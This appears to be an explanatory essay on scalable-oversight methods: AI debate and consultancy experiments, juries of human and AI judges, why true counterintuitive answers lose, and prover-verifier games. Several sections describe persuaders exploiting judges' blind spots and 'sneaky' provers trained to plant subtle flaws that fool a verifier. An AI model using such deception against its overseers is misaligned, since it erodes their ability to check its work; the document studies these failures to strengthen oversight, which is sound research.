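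In a 2026 study, Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people with no special knowledge of the ten scientific and technical topics. Participants first said what they believed about a general question, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded research and gave up. They chose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning a single copy acting as a consultant.

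| Procedure | General belief | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Correct | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate | Mistaken | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate | All | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | Correct | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Consultancy | Mistaken | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| Consultancy | All | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate corrected a similar share of wrong answers in both groups, 13 of 36 (36%) among judges with mistaken general beliefs and 6 of 18 (33%) among the others. It seems to have helped the first group more, but that group also had twice as many wrong answers to correct. These numbers are small, and only the overall improvement was statistically significant.

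Consultancy changed more minds than debate did. After consultancy, 41% of the judges who had been wrong switched to the right answer, but 44% of those who had been right switched to the wrong one. After debate, the figures were 35% and 11%. Consultancy also raised the judges' average confidence more, from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 for debate, but only debate made them more accurate.

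Another group read a debate about one statement and then answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. They were right 50.6% of the time before reading the debate and 58.4% afterwards, which was not significantly better than chance.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people had stronger opinions. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who assessed claims such as how well cloth masks work. GPT-4o served as both debater and consultant. Debate raised accuracy by almost the same amount in both groups, from 64.2% to 71.1% among people with mainstream views and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. Consultancy lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% and raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%.

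The sessions where the consultant argued against the judge's first answer work as a small both-sides test for each group. The consultant won over mainstream judges 78% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. For sceptics, the rates were 72% and 39%, a ratio of 1.8. Each percentage comes from between 40 and 76 sessions, so the difference between the groups could be partly due to chance. But the mainstream judges' generally accurate views about COVID-19 clearly didn't protect them from false arguments about particular claims.

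Debate changed fewer wrong answers when judges were more confident in them: 61.5% of those held with low confidence, 50% with moderate confidence and 33.3% with strong confidence. Confident judges may still have given the arguments as much weight as the others did. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of the right answer takes someone who is 70% sure of the wrong answer to 63% sure of the right one, but leaves someone who was 90% sure of the wrong answer still 69% sure of it. Both studies recorded a choice and a confidence rating, which don't translate directly into a probability, so their data can't show whether confident judges resisted the arguments or just had strong priors.

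Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges correct or mistaken beliefs through their instructions. Reading the same debates pushed Claude Sonnet 4 judges with opposite beliefs further apart. Their accuracy on a related question rose from 88.9% to 96.5% with the correct belief and fell from 14.7% to 5.6% with the mistaken one. Other models responded differently; debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% when it began with a mistaken belief.

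An AI model told to be a sceptic is a poor substitute for a real one, because it may already know the answer. Rahman and colleagues had models imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, and these judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for real people. The researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it for good reasons, so some may just have been playing the part.

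### What expertise changes

Suppose a persuader argues that a drug works because patients who took it lived longer. A statistician notices that patients had to live long enough to receive the drug, so the comparison would favor the drug even if it had no effect. Lay judges may all miss this, in which case adding more of them wouldn't expose the flaw.

But experts can also resist a good argument because they hold mistaken beliefs more strongly. In the early 1980s, a stomach specialist might have thought there was only a 2% chance that bacteria caused most ulcers. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20 would have raised this to 29%, while an outsider who began at 50% would have ended at 95%. A tester who recorded only verdicts might conclude that the specialist had found a flaw. But the specialist and the outsider would both have moved by 3.0 in log-odds, while the statistician who recognized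 the flaw in the drug argument wouldn't have moved at all.

An expert who isn't persuaded may still be wrong, perhaps out of loyalty to an old theory. The tester should ask the expert to identify the flaw in the argument, since an expert who can only say that the conclusion is implausible is reporting a prior. If the expert identifies a flaw, the tester should show it to the lay judges and to other experts. If the objection makes the lay judges withdraw their verdict, and the persuader can't answer it, the judges' agreement had depended on not knowing about the flaw.

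The tester can find out whose acceptance is better evidence by measuring each group's likelihood ratio on claims with known answers. Experts who reject many true claims can still have the higher ratio if they accept very few false ones. None of the debate studies above compared experts with lay judges.

Looking things up doesn't necessarily make up for a lack of expertise. Recchia and colleagues gave freelancers questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, along with GPT-4's answers. After doing research online, the freelancers were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. In a smaller preliminary experiment with an older model, people who could consult the model were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. A tester should therefore check that judges do better than they would by accepting whatever the persuader says.

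A better procedure can partly compensate for a weaker judge. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, the weakened AI judge was nearly as accurate when given the solver's reply as a normal AI judge was without it.

### When agreement adds little

Several judges can provide much stronger evidence than one, but only if they make different mistakes. If a shared bias makes every judge accept the same fifth of false claims, a thousand judges will still unanimously accept at least 20% of false claims. Even if they also accept every true claim, the likelihood ratio of their agreement is at most 5.

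Unanimity can even be weaker evidence than a split vote. The Talmud describes a court that had to acquit a defendant in a capital case if every judge voted to convict. Dewan, in *When Consensus Acquits*, explains this rule as a defence against rulers who might force the judges to agree. The same mathematics applies to judges who accept a claim for any common reason unrelated to its truth. Let *λ* be the chance that such a cause sways the whole panel. Otherwise, each of *n* judges independently gives the right verdict with probability *p*. Unanimous acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of

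[(1 − *λ*)*p*ⁿ + *λ*] / [(1 − *λ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *λ*]

With five judges who are each right 70% of the time:

| Chance of a common cause | Likelihood ratio if all five accept | 50% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 69 | 99% |
| 1% | 14 | 93% |
| 10% | 2.5 | 71% |
| 25% | 1.5 | 60% |

If four judges accept and one rejects, the ratio is 12.7 in every row, because in this model a single dissent rules out a common cause swaying the panel. Unanimity is weaker evidence than a four-to-one vote once the chance of a common cause exceeds about 1.2%. Adding judges makes unanimity even weaker evidence. At a 10% chance of a common cause, unanimous acceptance by 15 judges has a ratio of only 1.04, because 15 independent judges would hardly ever all agree. In practice, a bias may sway most of a panel but not all of it, so a lone dissent is weaker evidence against a common cause than it is in the model.

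AI judges are especially likely to share mistakes, because developers often train them on similar data with similar methods. *SLMJury* (2026) tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. The best panel of three was right only slightly more often than the best single model (89.61% vs. 89.55%), because the strongest models made mostly the same mistakes.

The tester can measure how much two judges' errors overlap on questions with known answers. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4% of questions. If both are wrong on 16%, the second judge catches only a fifth of the first one's errors.

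The result also depends on how the tester combines the judges' answers. *RoPoLL* proves that one corrupted AI judge can shift an ordinary average without limit, and proposes a robust average that tolerates corruption of up to half the panel. For example, if four judges each put a claim's probability at 20% and a fifth puts it at 99.99%, averaging their log-odds gives 68%, while the median is still 20%. But no robust average can correct a bias that most of the judges share.

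### Juries for exploitable judges

A persuader who discovers a judge's blind spot can exploit it repeatedly. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, treats such systematic errors as a weak point of debate. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues call exploiting these errors "judge hacking". According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris's group argued in 2026 that diverse juries could reduce judge hacking, but warned that shared biases would limit the benefit.

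Suppose a persuader can convince any one judge of 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If three judges err independently, the result depends on how many of them must agree:

| Rule | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| At least two of three | 97% | 22% | 4.5 |
| All three | 73% | 2.7% | 27 |

If the judges had identical blind spots, they would accept 30% of false claims under every rule. A persuader who knows who the judges are can also search for an argument that exploits all their weaknesses. Drawing the judges at random from a large pool, after the persuader has committed to its argument, makes this harder.

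Carro and colleagues tested juries with both people and AI models. They put human judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and combined their votes afterwards, so the members never met. With simple majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for human judges in the study. Weighting made only two more groups correct at each stage, so debate improved accuracy by the same amount with either method.

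In a separate experiment, people talked to each other after reading a debate. The discussion raised their average confidence from 66 to 71 but did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

It had worse effects on some AI panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven copies, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Requiring a panel of three to reach a consensus lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. This may be because the judges with mistaken beliefs followed their instructions more stubbornly.

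In panels of different models, the pattern reversed. With seven judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The reversal wasn't statistically significant with three judges. Each judge in these mixed panels also had a different invented personality, so the benefit may not have come only from mixing models.

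The debaters in these experiments defended assigned statements and didn't look for the falsehoods most likely to fool the jury, so the experiments provide little evidence about how a jury would fare against a persuader who had studied its members. A tester who uses a jury should collect every vote before the members talk, since a conversation can turn separate judgments into a shared one.

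## When a true answer fails the tests

Even a jury whose members vote independently will reject a true answer if they all find the false one easier to believe. When equally skilled persuaders argue for each answer under the same rules, the true answer then wins no more often than the false one, so the truth advantage on that question is zero or negative.

### Why judges prefer some false answers

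Sometimes a true answer fails because the judge's prior for it is too low. For example, a stomach specialist who doubted that bacteria cause ulcers can give a strong argument for the claim its full weight and still reject the claim.

The truth may also take much longer to explain than the error. One sentence is enough to claim that the American flag moved during the Moon landing, so there must have been wind. Someone replying has to explain that the flag hung from a horizontal rod, that the astronauts set it swinging, and that no air slowed it down. A judge in a hurry may take in only the claim about wind.

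A true answer may also fail because the judge lacks a concept needed to understand the explanation. Someone who thinks of infinity as a very large number will reject the proof that there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, and repeating the proof won't help. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* describes a "truth wins" effect, in which one person with the right answer persuades a mistaken majority when the group shares the concepts needed to demonstrate it. In the Wason selection task, for example, people decide which of four cards to turn over to test an if–then rule. According to *Due deference to denialism*, about 10% get it right alone and about 70% after group discussion. Without shared concepts, a correct minority may give way to the majority.

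A tester can often tell which problem a judge has. If the judge's log-odds moved as far as the evidence warranted, the problem was the prior. If the verdict changes when the judge has more time, the explanation was too long for the original test. If neither is true, the tester can teach the missing concept with an unrelated example and then repeat the argument.

### The Monty Hall problem

In the Monty Hall problem, named after the host of the American game show *Let's Make a Deal*, a contestant chooses one of three doors. A car is behind one door, and a goat is behind each of the others. The host knows where the car is and always opens one of the doors the contestant didn't choose to reveal a goat. The contestant may then keep the chosen door or switch to the other unopened door.

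Most people think switching makes no difference. Two closed doors remain, the car was equally likely to be behind either, and the host hasn't moved it, so each door seems to have a 50% chance.

Switching doubles the contestant's chance of winning. The first choice had a 1/3 chance of being right. The host can reveal a goat whether or not that choice was right, so seeing a goat doesn't change that chance, and the other closed door must have the remaining 2/3.

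Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. If the car is behind door 1, the host could have opened door 2 or door 3, and would have opened door 3 half the time. If the car is behind door 2, the host had to open door 3. The host's choice therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of door 2 over door 1.

The mistaken argument would be correct if the host had opened one of the other doors at random and happened to reveal a goat. Each remaining door would then have a 50% chance of hiding the prize, as Weiner notes in *Marilyn is tricked by a game show host*. The contestant sees the same goat in both cases, so it is easy to overlook how the host chose the door.

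| What the host does | Chance that switching wins |
|---|---|
| Always reveals a goat and offers a switch | 67% |
| Opens one of the other doors at random, and it has a goat | 50% |
| Offers a switch only if the first choice was right | 0% |

*Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 26 papers on why people get the problem wrong. Many people estimate their chances by dividing the number of prizes by the number of closed doors. They also expect to regret a loss more if they switched, which helps explain why they keep their first door even though they think the chances are equal. In a cross-cultural comparison, 79% to 87% kept their first door.

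### The reaction to vos Savant's answer

In September 1990 Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist known for her record IQ score, told readers of *Parade* magazine that they should switch doors. Tierney (1991) reported in *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* that she estimated she had received 10,000 letters, most of them disagreeing. Nearly 1,000 came from people with PhDs. Robert Sachs, a mathematics professor, wrote "You blew it!" and argued that each remaining door had a 50% chance. He later apologised and called the episode an intense professional embarrassment.

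At first, 92% of the letters from the public and 65% of those from universities opposed vos Savant's answer. According to Priceonomics, she wrote that by the end of 1992 agreement had risen to 56% among readers and 71% among academics. If the letters had been verdicts in a both-sides test, the truth advantage would have risen from −84 points to +12 for the public, and from −30 to +42 for academics. But people who write to magazines may not be typical, so these figures can't show how opinion changed among all her readers.

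The critics' one fair objection would have been that the original question didn't say the host must always offer a switch. When Tierney played the game with Monty Hall himself, Hall began offering a switch only when Tierney had already picked the car, and Tierney lost eight rounds in a row by following vos Savant's advice. But her academic critics had made the mistake about probability, and vos Savant said they hadn't raised this objection.

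### What changed people's minds

The most direct proof lists every case. If the contestant picks door 1, there are three equally likely places for the car:

| Car is behind | Host opens | Keeping door 1 | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 or door 3 | Wins | Loses |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | Loses | Wins |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | Loses | Wins |

A persuader on the other side can also make a list, splitting the first row in two, one for each door the host might open. This gives four cases, and switching wins in two of them. The list is misleading because the two new cases are each half as likely as the others. A judge who doesn't notice this can't tell which list to trust.

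Simulation avoids the argument. In *The Real-Life Adventures of a Decision Scientist*, Vazsonyi (1999) describes telling the problem to the famous mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős said that switching couldn't make a difference, and a diagram of the possible outcomes didn't persuade him. Vazsonyi then ran the game 100,000 times on a computer. Erdős reluctantly accepted the result but complained that he still didn't know the reason. A few days later another mathematician, Ron Graham, gave him an explanation he understood, but Vazsonyi couldn't follow it when Erdős repeated it to him.

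The hundred-door version makes the first choice look much worse. The contestant picks one door and the host opens 98 others, all with goats. The first door still has a 1% chance, so the other closed door has a 99% chance. In her first column, vos Savant used a million doors. Saenen and colleagues found that people switch more often when there are more doors, but most still say the last two doors have equal chances. But in one experiment, people who played with 10 or 50 doors gave the right probabilities more often than those who played with three.

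In most of the experiments where people played repeatedly, they learned to switch more often, but never every time, and they could rarely give the right probabilities. The more successful explanations drew attention to the host. In one, a contestant bets on one of three boxers, the other two fight, and the contestant may then switch to the winner, who has proved something that the contestant's own boxer hasn't. People who heard this version switched more often, and training with such examples also helped them give the right probabilities in the original problem.

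In *Erdos, Cars and Goats, and Bayes' Theorem*, Vazsonyi writes that he had seen verbal arguments convince many individuals, some of them of the wrong answer, but had never seen a single explanation convince many people. A test that uses only one explanation of a counterintuitive truth may therefore measure the explanation more than the judge. A fair test would let the persuaders on both the true and false sides try several explanations.

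People can also accept a surprising answer because they trust its source, but the belief may not spread. In an experiment reported in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs*, most participants adopted an unintuitive answer after seeing that an earlier participant was reliable. When they had to convince someone else, only a minority mentioned the reliable participant. Some said the answer was visible, although it had first looked wrong to them.

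### Continental drift

Experts can reject a true claim for decades. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then drifted apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists, especially in the United States, rejected the idea, and speakers at a 1926 symposium in New York were largely hostile. Many thought sunken land bridges could explain the fossils.

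Wegener suggested that tides and the Earth's rotation pushed the continents through the ocean floor, but in 1924 the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. A rebuttal test would have rejected continental drift because of this objection, which was correct but showed only that Wegener had the wrong mechanism.

Geologists lacked the idea that the sea floor moves. In the early 1960s, researchers proposed that new floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews argued that, since the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, the rock on either side of a ridge should have matching magnetic stripes. A survey published in 1966 found a nearly symmetrical pattern in the South Pacific, and by the end of the decade most geologists accepted that the continents move.

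A geologist in 1926 who gave continental drift a 5% chance might have been responding reasonably to the evidence. Recording that probability instead of rejecting the theory would have kept the question open, and a new finding with a likelihood ratio of 100 in favor of drift would have raised the probability to 84%.

### When debate favors the truth

Kovařík and Carey's model shows how a true answer can lose even if everyone follows the rules. The world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question is a number *f* that depends on some of them. The debate proceeds as follows:

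1. Both debaters see the whole world and state their answers, *a*₁ and *a*₂, at the same time.
2. They take turns revealing features truthfully until each has revealed *N*.
3. The judge calculates *f̂*, the average value of *f* over all the worlds that fit what they revealed.
4. The first debater scores |*f̂* − *a*₂| − |*f̂* − *a*₁|, and the second scores the negative of this.

Each debater therefore wants to be closer than the other to the judge's final estimate. The error of the debate is the distance between the winning answer and the truth. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if its error is zero in every possible world when both debaters play as well as possible. This always holds if *f* depends on no more than *N* features. With one more feature, the error can be as large as 1.

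Suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its bolts are sound. The judge initially gives each bolt an independent 50% chance of being sound, and so gives the bridge about a 0.1% chance of being safe. Every bolt is sound, but each debater can reveal only five facts. The honest debater reveals five sound bolts, and the other talks about the paint, which doesn't affect safety. The judge ends up 3% sure that the bridge is safe, so "unsafe" beats "safe". Either debater would do best by answering 3%, even though both know that the bridge is safe. With ten facts each, the honest debater could have proved it by revealing all ten bolts.

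Kovařík and Carey call a question unfair when one side needs a more complex argument than the other. For example, if a bridge depends on ten bolts, proving it safe requires showing that all ten are sound, while a single faulty bolt is enough to prove it unsafe.

Like people who misunderstand the Monty Hall problem, the judge in this model treats the revealed facts as if nobody had chosen them. If any bolt had been faulty, the dishonest debater would surely have revealed it. A judge who knew that both debaters had seen all the bolts could conclude from the dishonest debater's silence that the bridge was safe.

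Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order in which the debaters speak as a simple check. If that makes a large difference to their scores, the debate is probably far from the truth. But the check can miss unfair questions. In the bridge example, the order makes no difference, and the error is still 0.97.

A short debate also favors the error when the truth depends on many weak pieces of evidence. Suppose a judge starts at 50%. Twenty independent facts favor the truth, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and three favor the falsehood, each with a ratio of 8. If each debater can reveal only three facts, the combined ratio is 2³/8³, or 1/64, and the judge is only 1.5% sure of the truth. If the debate continues and the honest debater reveals one fact per round, that debater takes the lead in the tenth round, and after twenty rounds the judge is 99.95% sure. A tester should be suspicious of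 the result if one side still has good evidence to present when the debate ends.

### Strict and lenient rules

A tester can reject fewer true claims by making it easier for judges to accept a claim, but this also lets in more false ones. In the following invented example, 500 of 1,000 claims are true. Under the strict rule, a judge accepts a claim only if they are at least 90% sure of it after a rebuttal. Under the lenient rule, the judge only has to think the claim is more likely true than not.

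| Kind of claim | Number | Accepted under the strict rule | Accepted under the lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive and true | 400 | 320 | 380 |
| Counterintuitive and true | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Intuitive and false | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Counterintuitive and false | 400 | 4 | 40 |
| **All true claims** | **500** | **330** | **430** |
| **All false claims** | **500** | **24** | **100** |

The strict rule admits 24 falsehoods and loses 170 truths, while the lenient rule admits 100 falsehoods and loses 70 truths. Of the claims that judges accept, 93% are true under the strict rule and 81% under the lenient one. The lenient rule saves 100 truths but admits 76 more falsehoods, so it is better if losing a truth is more than 76% as bad as admitting a falsehood.

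The strict rule rejects a third of all truths but 90% of the counterintuitive ones, a difference that is lost when results are reported only as totals. Under this rule, judges accept 10% of counterintuitive truths and 20% of intuitive falsehoods. The lenient rule raises these rates to 50% and 60%, which leaves the same 10-point gap in favor of the falsehoods. Testers should therefore report results separately for claims that judges found plausible and implausible beforehand.

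### Refusing to be persuaded

A judge who faces skilled persuaders may refuse to let any argument change their mind, however good it seems. Scott Alexander has called this epistemic learned helplessness. It makes sense when a persuader's likelihood ratio is close to 1.

A judge who accepts every intuitive claim in the table and rejects all the others, whatever anyone says, accepts 400 truths and 100 falsehoods. The lenient rule admits the same number of falsehoods and 30 more truths, so in this case using it is better than refusing to listen.

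But suppose a better persuader could convince the lenient judge of half the counterintuitive falsehoods, the same rate as for counterintuitive truths. The lenient rule would then admit 260 falsehoods. Refusing to listen would admit 160 fewer falsehoods and 30 fewer truths, which is usually better. But it would still miss all 100 counterintuitive truths, and claims like Wegener's may be far more valuable than the average truth.

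Experts usually have less reason to refuse to update on arguments in their own field, because they are often good enough at spotting bad ones that being convinced is real evidence. This is partly how new ideas spread in science. If AI systems learned to convince experts of falsehoods as easily as truths, experts would have good reason to stop updating on arguments too, and research could slow down. People would also lose experts' help in assessing the AI's arguments. An AI this persuasive would probably know more than the experts, so their opinions would matter less, but people would still have to decide whether to trust it.

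A less drastic policy lets an argument change what the judge investigates, but not yet what they believe. Someone who is sure that switching makes no difference can keep that opinion and still agree to play the game 20 times.

### Splitting the claim into steps

A judge who rejects a conclusion may accept every step that leads to it. The Monty Hall argument has three steps:

1. The first choice is right in one game out of three.
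2. The host can always reveal a goat, so seeing one doesn't change that chance.
3. The car must be behind one of the two closed doors, so the other door has a 2/3 chance.

Most people who say the chances are equal reject the second step. Once the tester knows this, the persuader can focus on the host's behavior. In one experiment that Saenen and colleagues reviewed, people did better when they compared the usual host with one who offers a switch only to contestants who have picked the car.

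Kovařík and Carey suggest letting debaters make general claims that an opponent can try to disprove. In the bridge debate, the honest debater could say that all ten bolts are sound, and the opponent would have to name a faulty one. The judge could then inspect that bolt, so one round would be enough.

When judges are unreliable, splitting a sound argument into more steps makes them more likely to reject it. If a judge accepts each true step 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, the judge will accept every step of a three-step argument 73% of the time, but every step of a ten-step argument only 35% of the time. Letting the persuader explain a rejected step again would help, though it would also give a dishonest persuader another chance to get a false step accepted.

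Mathematicians can avoid this problem by having a computer check every step. Many researchers expected the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work grows as the matrices get larger, to be 2. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4, with the exponent formalised in the proof checker Lean, as Andreas Maier reported that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Lean applies the same rules whether a conclusion is surprising or obvious. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend.

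### Testing predictions

If two answers predict different results, the judge can compare them without following either argument. In Tierney's first games with Hall, Tierney won four cars in ten rounds by keeping the first door and eight in ten by switching. This result is 4.9 times as likely if switching wins two thirds of the time as if both strategies win half the time. Someone who was 90% sure that switching makes no difference should still have been 65% sure after seeing this result.

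*Nation's Mathematicians Guilty of Innumeracy* (Posner, 1991) reports that vos Savant asked teachers to have their classes play 400 rounds, half with switching and half without. A typical result would have a likelihood ratio of more than a billion, enough to overcome almost any prior.

Prediction tests can also improve on the choice between strict and lenient rules. In the earlier example, 100 truths and 76 falsehoods pass the lenient rule but fail the strict one. Suppose the tester checks a prediction from each of these claims, and 90% of the truths and 5% of the falsehoods pass. If the tester accepts these along with the claims that passed the strict rule, the total would be 420 truths and 28 falsehoods. That is nearly as many truths as the lenient rule accepts, and only slightly more falsehoods than the strict rule does.

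The persuader has to make the prediction before anyone knows the result, and it must not also follow from the rival answer. Finding such a prediction can take a long time. Wegener thought repeated measurements would show Greenland moving away from Europe by many metres a year, and early surveys seemed to support this. Greenland actually moves about two centimetres a year, far too little for the instruments of his time to detect.

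## Training a verifier against a persuader told to deceive

Proof checkers such as Lean work only for claims that people can state formally. For other claims, AI developers can try to train a more reliable judge by running a both-sides test thousands of times, in what researchers call a prover-verifier game. A prover model argues sometimes for correct answers and sometimes for wrong ones, and a verifier model learns to tell which answers are correct. If the training works, the likelihood ratio of the verifier's acceptance rises, so its acceptance is stronger evidence that an answer is correct.

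### Who has to move first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea with small neural networks. In one task, the verifier has to identify the colour of a plus sign in a grid of red and blue squares. It can see only part of the grid, so the prover sends it a position to look at. The prover always argues for the same colour. If the plus is that colour, the prover learns to send its position. Otherwise, the prover sends the position of whatever looks most like a plus of that colour, and the verifier looks there and rejects the claim.

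A verifier can also do well in training by spotting some quirk in the prover's messages that gives away its lies. To rule this out, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. They also searched directly for the messages most likely to convince it. The verifier still accepted every true claim, and it rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and 99% of those with optimised messages. A verifier that had trained only with a cooperative prover accepted everything, true or false. (The paper's tables label these rejection rates as precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, but that can't be zero for a verifier that accepts every true claim.)

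Whether the game works depends on the order of moves. A move here means settling on a strategy, such as which messages to send or which ones to accept. Anil and colleagues analysed eight orders, which have four outcomes:

| Who settles on a strategy first | When the verifier learns the problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | After settling on a strategy | Every equilibrium is complete and sound |
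| Both at once | After settling on a strategy | Some equilibria are sound, but in others the verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover | After settling on a strategy | The prover sends useless messages |
| Anyone | Before settling on a strategy | The verifier just gives the right answer to that problem and learns nothing about checking |

The prover sends useless messages because of how the game scores it. Its penalty for each claim is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier gives the claim. Suppose half of the claims are true. If the prover sends good evidence for those, the verifier learns to accept them and to give all the others a probability of zero, which makes the penalty for the others infinite. If the prover sends the same message every time, the verifier can do no better than give every claim a probability of one half, and the penalty is only 0.69 per claim. Anil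 and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true.

A verifier that moves first can commit to accepting only evidence it has checked. The prover's best response is then to supply good evidence whenever it has some. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example also benefits from moving first. If the judge could instead move first and commit to convicting only when at least 95% sure of guilt, the prosecutor's best investigation would incriminate about 2% of innocent defendants rather than 43%.

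### Helpful and sneaky provers

OpenAI researchers later tried the game with language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). They first trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its answers improved, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to check each solution made more mistakes than they had with solutions from the original model.

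The researchers then trained a prover and a much smaller verifier together:

1. They divided problems with known answers into one set for the verifier and one for the prover.
2. They trained the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each.
3. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning. For each problem, they randomly told it either to be helpful and solve the problem, or to be sneaky and add a subtle flaw that changed the answer.
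4. They added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data.
5. They reset both models and began another round with the new data.

The reward depended on the prover's role, whether its answer was correct, and how the verifier's score compared with the average for similar attempts. For a solution that scored 0.5 above average, the rewards were:

| Role | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
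|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sneaky | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Any solution with an average or lower score earned −1, whatever the role or answer.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that gave the prover the verifier's score if its answer suited its role, and a fixed penalty otherwise. This worked less well, probably because the helpful and sneaky provers soon developed different writing styles, and the verifier could then recognise the sneaky prover by its style without checking any mathematics. With the reward in the table, the styles also diverged in the first round, but by the last round a small model could hardly tell them apart.

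Their main theorem connects an ideal version of the game, in which the verifier moves first, to completeness and soundness. In every equilibrium, the helpful prover always gives a correct solution that the verifier fully accepts, and the verifier gives every incorrect solution a score of zero. If some incorrect solution scored higher, the sneaky prover would switch to it. The verifier's strategy accounts for this response, so the verifier does better by scoring every incorrect solution zero.

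The theorem assumes that the provers can produce any solution to any problem, and that a solution that suits the prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't. The reward in the table violates the second assumption, since a helpful prover loses only 0.5 for a convincing wrong solution but 1 for an unconvincing correct one. The theorem therefore helps explain why such training might work, but it guarantees nothing about the models that Kirchner and colleagues trained.

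The sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier in later rounds, and the flaws in its solutions became harder to spot. One solution from a late round calculates how much paint two flatmates need for 1,150 square feet of wall. It uses the correct coverage of 400 square feet per gallon, but gives 1,150 divided by 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three. Every later step follows correctly from that mistake.

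The size of the verifier mattered too. The training worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover. With a verifier ten times smaller than the smallest in that range, the prover wrote nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because similar models can more easily predict each other's mistakes.

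### Whether people can check the answers too

Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 verdicts from 75 people, who judged solutions with the same 45-second limit. Over the rounds of training, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these about as accurately as the original model's solutions, although the trained prover solved many more problems. This is surprising because nobody had trained the prover to make its solutions clear to people.

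But the wrong solutions in this experiment were the helpful prover's own mistakes, so it doesn't show how well people would resist a prover trying to fool them. A smaller pilot with ten people did include sneaky solutions, and people became worse at judging them as the training went on. The pilot is weak evidence, because the participants saw the rounds in order over a month and may have been learning or getting tired. Still, it suggests that the same training could improve people's verdicts on an honest model and worsen them on a dishonest one.

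The training also made the prover less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%. They tried to avoid the tax by separating solving from explaining. A solver first learns only to get correct answers. A translator then rewrites each solution so that the verifier can check it, but must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which knows the correct answer, argues for a wrong one.

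| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy hardly changed. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the comparison with the ordinary game may be unfair, because the prover in that game could not reason before writing its proof. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

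Separating the tasks also creates a risk. The solver was wrong 43% of the time, and in those cases a faithful translator has to write an explanation for a wrong answer. The explanation also may not reflect how the solver reached its answer. Users of such a system would depend entirely on the verifier to catch the solver's mistakes.

### Whether the evidence supports the verdict

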